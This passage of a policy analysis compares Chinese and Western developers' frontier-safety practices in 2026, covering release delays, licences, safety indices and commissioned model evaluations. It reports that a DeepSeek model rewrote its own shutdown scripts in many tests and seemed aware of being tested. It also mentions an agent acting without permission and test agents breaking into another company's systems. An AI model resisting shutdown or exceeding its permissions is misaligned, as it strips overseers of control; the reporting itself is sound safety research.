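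The delay was also narrower than the announcement implied, because it applied mainly to the weights. 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports that Zhipu opened its paid API on 19 August, at the same price as for GLM-5.2, so paying customers had access for the last nine days of the delay. They may not have had every feature, since eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a tiered system that reserved sensitive attack features for vetted partners. But Zhipu could earn money from the model before other hosts could offer it, so the delay may have cost the company almost nothing.

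Zhipu had also released GLM-5.2 in two steps. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reported that customers could use only the hosted version on 14 June, and CAISI reported that the weights came out on 16 June. In August, Zhipu lengthened the gap between the hosted release and the weights and gave a safety reason for it. The reason was new, but the extra wait was probably less than two weeks.

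IT之家 reported that the developer released the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, gives the date as 25 August, which would shorten the delay to eleven days.

### What the licence requires

Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. The licence for GLM-5.3 is nearly the same but adds one condition. A company must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use if it meets two tests:

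- It sells access to models or fine-tuning in a way that gives customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data.
- It and its affiliates have earned more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into their own products or only pass requests on to another host.

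The review could help because the largest cloud companies can offer a model to many customers. But these companies tend to have security teams already, and the condition doesn't cover smaller hosts or criminals who run the model privately. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding, a formality, or a way to gain leverage over competitors.

KIberblick reasonably argues that the release of GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. Even the most compressed version of the model takes up 217 gigabytes, and someone who can afford the hardware to run it could also have paid for hosted access. However, Zhipu can't cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model, as a host could. People had downloaded it more than 94,000 times by 2 September.

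### The smaller model that Zhipu did not hold back

Zhipu treated GLM-5.3-Flash differently. On 27 August, one day before the larger model's weights came out, it revealed that the anonymous model Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights at the same time, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence, so even the largest cloud companies can offer it without a security review.

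Flash has about 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the larger model. Smaller models are usually weaker, which is a reason to delay only the larger one, but size is a poor substitute for a cyber test, especially when Zhipu had just doubled a model's ExploitBench score without making it bigger. noze counted more than 441,000 downloads of Flash by 2 September, almost five times as many as for the larger model. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking skill, Zhipu put its main precaution on the model that fewer people downloaded.

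### Moonshot's change between July and October

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on schedule in July, even though a government test had just raised a concern. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the planned release date given in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

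The same assessment found K3 well behind the best American models at building attacks, so Moonshot could have reasonably judged that the weights added little danger. But the company doesn't seem to have used the licence to reduce the risk. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the main conditions, which are commercial. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the largest users must display the Kimi K3 name. Zhipu's condition has a similar structure but requires a security review instead of a business deal.

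Moonshot had changed its approach by 24 October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), which draws on the same Reuters reporting, reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments. The company wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting flaws without harming its general programming ability.

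Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Moonshot's report answers the fourth and fifth questions better than anything Zhipu published, because it identifies what the company changed and how much difference that made. The precautions also remain in the model after it is downloaded.

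However, the precautions had a modest effect. The model still succeeded at about nine-tenths of the rate it would have reached without them, and Moonshot says it remained better at cyberattacks than the previous version. Because the test is internal, outsiders can't tell whether the 9.5-point drop came from the hardest attacks or a random mix of tasks.

Someone could also teach the model what Moonshot left out. Zhipu more than doubled GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench through post-training alone, which suggests that this could work. Retraining a model of roughly three trillion parameters would be expensive, probably too expensive for most criminals but not for a well-funded state.

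Moonshot said it tries not to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber ability. This is close to a rule for releases and more specific than Zhipu's explanation, but it may rarely stop a release. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the "absolute limit" includes closed models, a developer could stay behind it and still publish a more dangerous model every few months.

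Moonshot's absence from both sets of safety pledges was a poor guide to what it would do in October 2026.

### ByteDance's data and safety department

TechNode reports that in August 2026 ByteDance formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, with the same rank as Seed (its model development team) and Douyin (its Chinese video app). Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, runs it. This reorganisation is weaker evidence than a changed release would be.

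The department's high rank could give its staff some influence over releases, but little of the work described in the report is frontier safety. The department grew out of a global data team from 2023. It finds and cleans training data, generates synthetic data, sets standards and checks data quality for ByteDance's models. Wang's background also fits content safety better than weapons or loss of control.

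Data work can still matter for severe risks, as Moonshot's filtering shows. A department that controls training data is well placed to remove dangerous biology or hacking material. There is no evidence yet that ByteDance has asked its department to do this, or that the department has delayed or changed a model.

### How restricted Western releases differ

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the closest Western comparison, because Anthropic also restricted it over its hacking ability. The company announced the model in spring 2026 and limited access to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same abilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. Participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

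| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Weights withheld, with selected partners going first | Hacking data removed from training | Access limited to trusted defenders |
| Length | About two weeks | Lasts until someone retrains the model | Months, with no fixed release of weights |
| Can the developer tighten it later? | No, once the weights are out | No, once the weights are out | Yes |
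| Published reason | Cyber ability grew faster than expected | Avoid extending the limit of cyber ability | Give defenders a head start |

The biggest difference is that Anthropic can still tighten its restrictions, whereas Zhipu had to get its precautions right before 28 August because it could not reverse its decision afterwards. Yet Zhipu gave itself much less time than Anthropic did.

OpenAI has also given limited groups of partners early access to its most advanced models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August, OpenAI and Anthropic both required organisations to register before using the models best at building attacks. Zhipu's restrictions on the weights ended after two weeks, while the American companies' registration rules had no announced end date.

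Some of this difference comes from the companies' business models, since Anthropic and OpenAI would keep the weights of their best models private even without safety concerns. The limits on who could use the models are better evidence of caution, because the companies turned away paying customers. By the summer, though, these limits weren't entirely voluntary, since the US government had begun to review frontier models as part of their release.

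The Western approach also hinders defenders. After OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, safeguards on leading American models blocked the company's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A defender with an open-weight model doesn't depend on another company's filter. This is a good argument for eventually releasing a model like GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show that two weeks of testing was enough.

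### Caution, publicity or fear of regulation

Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, thought Zhipu's delay showed that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models. As far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia AI isn't fully independent, since it wrote a risk framework with Zhipu three months later. But KIberblick, which has no such connection, also found it notable that a company known for fast releases had postponed one over cyber risk.

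The launch was also good publicity, since saying a model is too capable to release immediately advertises its abilities. The day it warned about the model, Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten leading American models on CyberGym, opened its site listing discovered flaws and offered to scan open-source projects. "It must also have an open shield," the company wrote on X. If Zhipu mainly wanted attention, it seems to have got less than it hoped for in China. A week after the launch, 钛媒体 asked why the stronger model hadn't dominated people's feeds.

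A desire for publicity explains Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 better than it explains Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Zhipu could advertise its model's full cyber scores while it waited, but Moonshot gave up almost ten points on a test of a skill that customers may want. Moonshot probably gained some goodwill from the announcement, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connected to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Still, it could have got similar headlines from a short delay without weakening its model.

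Both companies also had reason to expect government action. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift in China might be imminent. The Trump administration was considering rules for open models when Zhipu launched its model, and Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) describes White House concern about Chinese open models in particular. A company that expects stricter rules might show restraint early in the hope of avoiding them.

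The timing makes this plausible for Zhipu but less certain for Moonshot. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology only a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had to filter the data before or during training, so it almost certainly started doing so before the proposal became public. It may have known the controls were coming or responded to the earlier warnings about open weights.

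## Comparing Chinese and Western developers through outside assessments

The leading Chinese developers fell further behind the leading Western ones between December 2025 and July 2026, judging by the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index mostly measures what companies disclose, but tests of the models themselves show some Chinese progress. In November 2026, Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned of severe risks from a DeepSeek model.

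### How the AI Safety Index works

For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded six Western companies and three Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute produces the scores in four steps:

1. Its staff gather evidence on 37 indicators from model cards, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. Zhipu answered the survey. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.
2. They sort the evidence into six domains.
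3. Reviewers grade each company in the domains closest to their own expertise, and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count. The standards are absolute, so a company gains nothing from having worse competitors.
4. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth nothing.

Three of the domains relate closely to frontier safety. The risk assessment domain covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. The safety frameworks domain covers a company's published rules on severe risks. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for controlling future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

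The other three domains are broader. The current harms domain includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use. Governance and accountability is mostly about company structure and whistleblowing, and information sharing covers openness and public policy. These three domains make up half of the overall score, so a company could raise it noticeably without doing any more frontier-safety work.

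The panel includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers received a summary of Chinese AI rules so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the Western practice of voluntary disclosure.

The index covers only three of the seven Chinese companies that matter most here, omitting Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent. The institute chose companies partly from a public leaderboard in April 2026, and kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it had no model in the top ten.

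The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. In early December, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition of its index as the latest, so no index score yet reflects either decision.

### How the size of the gap depends on the comparison

The previous edition came out in December 2025. Putting the two side by side shows how each company's score changed:

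| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Zhipu | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
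| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | – |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI's grade fell after its score dropped by 0.03, while Alibaba kept its D- after a drop almost four times as large. The institute's report also lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

In summer 2026, the three Chinese companies scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47, an average of 0.74. The top three Western companies averaged 2.32, which is 1.58 higher. If all six Western companies are included, their average is 1.54 and the gap is 0.80.

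The frontier-safety gap is a difference between leading developers, so 1.58 is the more relevant figure. The smaller figure is useful for judging whether Western companies are generally safer than Chinese ones. On these scores they often aren't, as Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI and Mistral.

The choice matters even more for the trend:

| Western companies in the comparison | Gap in Winter 2025 | Gap in Summer 2026 |
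|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| The same three, plus Meta and xAI | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| All of these, plus Mistral | – | 0.80 |

Among companies that appear in both editions, the gap between Western and Chinese developers grew by about 0.2 or 0.3 points. The gap between the best company on each side, Anthropic and Zhipu, also grew, from 1.55 to 1.78. Averaging every Western company in each edition makes the gap shrink slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80, but only because the institute added Mistral, which had the lowest score of all.

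Almost all of this growth came from lower Chinese scores. The three Chinese companies lost an average of 0.30 points, compared with 0.04 for the top three Western companies. DeepSeek accounted for about 60% of the Chinese decline.

### Why the Chinese scores fell

The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition show where the three companies lost ground:

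| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ to F | D to F | D to F |
| Safety frameworks | D- to D- | F to D- | F to F |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | F to F |
| Current harms | D to C- | D+ to C- | D+ to D- |
| Governance and accountability | D to F | D+ to D- | D to F |
| Information sharing | C- to D | D+ to D | C- to D- |

Zhipu and Alibaba improved on current harms, the domain closest to content safety, and both now have better grades there than Meta. All three Chinese companies fell to an F on risk assessment, the domain that most directly covers testing for severe risks.

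The lower grades may reflect changes in the review rather than less testing by the companies. Two of the eight winter reviewers left the panel and Trager joined it. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell on risk assessment, from B to C+, so the reviewers may have judged that domain more strictly in the summer.

A stricter panel probably can't explain the whole difference, because the Western leaders' overall scores barely moved. But it may explain part of it, since reviewers who had become less tolerant of missing documents would have marked down the companies that publish the fewest.

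Zhipu's fall is the most surprising. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had begun to share more about how it assesses risks, and credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. Six months later, the reviewers still thought Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, but they found little of substance to assess in its testing.

### What the developers reported about dangerous capabilities

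The institute's appendix lists what each company had reported about its flagship model. This is more useful than the grades, because anyone can check it without relying on the panel's judgment. The table shows whether a company had reported an evaluation in each of five areas:

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Deception | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
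| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
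| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |

The Western companies had reported evaluations in 22 of 30 possible cases, and the Chinese companies in none of 15. This count treats a thorough study and a single benchmark as equal, which makes xAI's testing look better than it was. The reviewers criticized it for "gaping holes".

The best Western reports connect a result to a threshold. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could find the mistakes in 52 laboratory protocols and compared it with 12 PhD scientists. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for biological risk, the level at which its framework requires extra safeguards. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the more serious level above it. Meta judged that Muse Spark would be "high risk" for chemistry and biology without safeguards, and released the model with safeguards in place.

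Among the Chinese companies, Zhipu comes closest to reporting a risk assessment. It published GLM-5's score of 43.2% on the CyberGym hacking test, but presented it as a measure of the model's skill and didn't discuss the danger, so the Future of Life Institute didn't count it as risk assessment. The appendix also notes that Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. This suggests that Zhipu ran some tests and didn't publish the results.

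The evidence on Alibaba is a little inconsistent. Reviewers praised the company for disclosing its model's tendency towards misaligned behaviour, yet the appendix has no entry for Qwen under deception. The praise appears in the current-harms domain, where reviewers also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission.

The Western leaders have serious omissions too. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task with the model and another without it. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of the model, and it finished that testing only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period.

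The gap in reported testing was therefore very large in June 2026, even though Western companies fell well short of what the reviewers wanted. None of them scored above a C+ on risk assessment.

### What the Western retreat on pausing does to the gap

The four Western companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so in different ways. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. One reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also weakened its pledge.

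The reviewers summed up the new position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". They worried that this encourages a race to the bottom, since each company can point to another's weaker rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a joint pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

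The retreat has had very little effect on the scores, so it has barely narrowed the measured gap. On safety frameworks, Google DeepMind slipped from C+ to C, OpenAI stayed at C+, Anthropic rose from C+ to B-, and Meta rose from D+ to C-. The reviewers graded the whole framework, including its definitions, threat models and outside reviews, and the rest of Anthropic's document was more detailed than any other company's.

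If a harsher panel had taken a point off each of the top three companies for safety frameworks, their overall scores would each have dropped by a sixth of a point, because that domain is one of six. The gap with the Chinese companies would have shrunk from 1.58 to about 1.41 without making anyone using a Chinese model safer, and people relying on the Western pledges would have been less safe.

Counting only broken promises would also be a mistake, because it would rank DeepSeek and Alibaba above Anthropic simply for never having published a pledge to pause. In the summer of 2026, the Western leaders still had written thresholds, though there was less reason than before to believe they would stop at them, while the three Chinese companies had published none.

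### How Concordia AI's monitor measures risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform relies on model tests rather than company documents. It covers 15 developers around the world and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The platform gives each model two scores in each domain. The capability score measures how well the model does at tasks that could contribute to harm, such as exploiting software flaws. The safety score measures how well it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or answers honestly. The platform combines the two into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

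This means a model can become riskier without its safeguards getting worse. If a new version is much better at hacking but refuses as often as the old one, its risk index goes up. A very capable model can still have a low index if its safety score is high enough.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index had risen in every domain over the previous year, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. The main reason seems to have been that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. In one test of exploiting software flaws, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year.

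The differences between model families don't follow a simple national pattern:

- OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a low and stable risk index in all four domains.
- DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax's models had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines.
- Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology.
- xAI's Grok models became much riskier on loss of control.

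The declines at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax are some of the better evidence that Chinese developers have improved. Models rarely become less capable from one version to the next, so the declines probably came from better safeguards. However, part of the safety score depends on refusals, which users can remove from open-weight models.

Safeguards were also poor across much of the industry. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on honesty. So a Chinese model could easily be typical of the industry yet far behind Claude.

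Later reports were less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but that there had been no progress on loss of control. In August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform three weeks earlier, so some of the increase may come from changes to the tests or the scale.

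### The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned

The newest evidence on any Chinese company is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings.

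The assessment covers most of what DeepSeek left out of its own safety report on R1. It compares the model with DeepSeek's previous version, two other Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, DeepSeek's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed models and the best open-weight ones:

| Area | Main finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
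| Cyber offence | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make certain dual-use laboratory tasks easier |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model tested |
| Manipulation | Worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, and more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, though less so than other models |
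| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long periods |

The most striking result is that the model rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use, and it isn't clear whether these figures are too high or too low.

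Guardrails made a large difference elsewhere too. The safety scores of DeepSeek's model fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers tried to get around its protections, and guardrails improved the results by 18.2 to 47.3 points. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. As with R1, the downloaded weights don't include these guardrails.

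Concordia AI tested the model through an online service and could see only its inputs and outputs, so it couldn't test a retrained version, as recommended in the framework it wrote with Zhipu the same month. Its findings on the model's capabilities are best read as a minimum.

The timing is another weakness. The "0813" in the model's name presumably refers to 13 August, and the results appeared more than three months later. At least some of the comparisons must have come after 13 August, since Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 the next day. There is no sign that any result influenced DeepSeek's decision to release the model.

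Even so, this is the biggest change in DeepSeek's published frontier-safety record since 2024. Its V4 model had an empty row in the summer index. By November, the company had paid for tests of severe risks and accepted the publication of some unflattering results. Reviewers had criticised even the Western leaders for a lack of independent review. They had also criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their outside testers, and the same objection applies to DeepSeek.

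The assessment will probably raise DeepSeek's next index score slightly. If the panel gave the company one more point for risk assessment, its overall score would go from 0.47 to about 0.64. The Chinese average would rise to 0.80, and the gap with the top three Western companies would shrink from 1.58 to 1.52.

### What governments and state-linked bodies found

Government testers have mostly assessed how capable Chinese models are and how easily they can be misused. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) counted only three assessments of Chinese models from the US Commerce Department by June 2026 and found that they had come out weeks or months late. He wants the department to publish within 72 hours of a model's release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July came out sooner, before the model's weights were released.

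CAISI's tests put the original DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to the journalist Hong in the South Korean outlet Digital Today. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and judged the model the most capable Chinese one at the time. UK AISI estimated a smaller lag in cyber ability, which is compatible with CAISI's eight-month estimate if DeepSeek is relatively strong at cyber tasks.

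The US and UK tests found weak safeguards on models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Remler cites a finding that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

Remler argues that these assessments should focus on what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better at it. He thinks relative rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This is a good reason to report absolute levels, for American models as much as for Chinese ones. The American models were more capable in the government's own cyber tests.

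Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that an attacker also needs expertise and computing power. Anthropic had both when its security team used Mythos to find serious flaws. We therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score how many people could do harm with a model. Neither the government tests nor Concordia AI's risk index measures this.

CAICT, a body under China's industry ministry, tested 15 leading Chinese models in July 2025, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated 11 of them at least medium risk (nine medium and two high), three low risk and one "controllable", according to the translation in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

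CAICT was more candid here than in its summary of company pledges, but the results have limited value for comparing developers. It tested coding models, none of them Western, and anonymised most of the results it reported. For example, it wrote that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had risen by 200% under attack, without naming the model.

Other parts of CAICT's work are closer to content safety. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. CAICT opened registration for another round of tests in 2026 and planned to run them in June and July, issue certificates and publish the results. According to ChinAI, the round includes tests of AI agents, smartphones and development platforms, but none of these is clearly a test for weapons or loss of control.

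### Where the measures disagree

Outside assessments disagree most clearly about DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F, while Concordia AI found that the company's guarded model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Timing explains part of the difference, since the institute's index stopped collecting evidence almost six months before Concordia AI's assessment appeared. But the results would probably differ even with the same dates, because the institute's reviewers graded the company on its published practices, while Concordia AI tested a model. A company can say almost nothing about safety and still release a model that isn't especially dangerous.

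Zhipu, by contrast, has the highest index score of the three Chinese companies, partly because it answers surveys and shares more information. But it also makes GLM-5.3, which had the best cyber performance of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. Zhipu's higher score therefore doesn't mean that its models are less dangerous than DeepSeek's.

Assessments also disagree because they treat capability differently. In a government cyber test, the American models look the most dangerous because they are the best at attacking. On Concordia AI's monitor in 2025, Claude and GPT had the lowest risk because strong safeguards offset their ability. Both results can be right, since the government test better shows what would happen if the safeguards failed, while the monitor better shows what an ordinary user can get from the models.

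The difference matters less for open-weight models, including most of the leading Chinese ones, because once a user has removed the safeguards, a model's capability is a close measure of its real risk.

Despite these differences, the index and the monitor both rate Anthropic and OpenAI highest among the companies they cover, and both find serious weaknesses at xAI. Neither supports ranking every Western company above every Chinese one.

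### How independent the assessors are

Concordia AI both assesses AI developers and works with them. It co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's framework with the lab and the open-weight version with Zhipu. It also runs the risk monitor and advises other companies, and DeepSeek paid it for the November assessment. Its newsletter is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese AI safety, and in July 2026 it published a new edition of its report on the state of the field.

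None of this makes its findings wrong. Few other organisations have the skills and contacts to do this work, and a test in which DeepSeek's model resisted shutdown in 40% of cases reflects poorly on the company. But if the monitor, the newsletter and the DeepSeek assessment all point to progress, that is closer to one well-informed opinion than to three, because the same people are behind them. The same blind spots about which risks to test for may also affect all three.

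The other assessors also have connections and interests. CAICT drafted the December 2024 commitments and depends on companies' cooperation for its tests. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 jointly, so their work counts as a single test. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey.

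American officials and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works with Chinese developers, separately found that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak without added protection. Their agreement makes the finding more believable, because the officials have a motive to make Chinese models look unsafe and Concordia has a motive to make them look better. The evidence that Chinese safeguards have improved is less reliable, because most of it comes from Concordia.

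## Separating company initiative from state demands

In 2026, no published Chinese rule appears to have required developers to test a model for severe risks before releasing it. From September 2025, officials increasingly addressed these risks, but only through guidance, voluntary tests and promises of later rules. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore went beyond the published requirements when they changed their practices in the second half of 2026. It is much harder to tell whether officials had privately asked them to.

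### Why the source of a change matters

A company that acts because of a rule will do what the rule measures and may stop there. For example, the February 2024 data standard gives a company a reason to clean its training data until 96% of a sample complies, but no reason to clean it further.

A company acting on its own can do more than the state requires, but it can also change its mind, as the leading Western developers did about their pledges to pause. State rules are harder to drop, and they also apply to companies that would rather do nothing.

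Whether a safety measure was the company's idea or the state's also affects how likely other developers are to adopt it. If Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability because officials wanted it to, Alibaba and Tencent will probably do something similar soon, but if it was Moonshot's own idea, its competitors may never follow.

### What a company must do before launching a chatbot

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The main binding rules for chatbots are the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. A company generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

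The assessment mainly covers content safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of Asia Society essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), describes the measures as focused on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and information control. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability and still pass if its answers were acceptable.

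The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require a company to register its chatbot, but they don't require a separate check before it publishes the model's weights.

Newer binding rules have done little to change this. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation that sets requirements for companion chatbots. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that it adds no new legal requirements. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

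The courts may give developers a broader reason to be careful. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a recent Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers have a higher duty of care for more autonomous systems. A company that ignored a well-known danger might find it harder to defend itself in court, but a duty of care doesn't specify which tests to run.

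### How frontier risks entered official documents

Officials and state-backed bodies took six main steps on frontier risk between September 2025 and November 2026. None of them binds developers:

| Step | Who it is aimed at | What a developer must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Developers, service providers and users | Nothing |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Companies that submit products for testing | Nothing, unless it wants CAICT's assessment |
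| New working group on AI safety standards, March 2026 | The people who draft standards | Nothing until a standard appears |
| Internet regulator's warning, 1 September 2026 | The general public | Nothing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Developers, service providers and users | Nothing by law, though regulators may judge it by the framework |
| Planning agency's promise, November 2026 | Officials who write laws and standards | Nothing until a law or standard appears |

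The two frameworks come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

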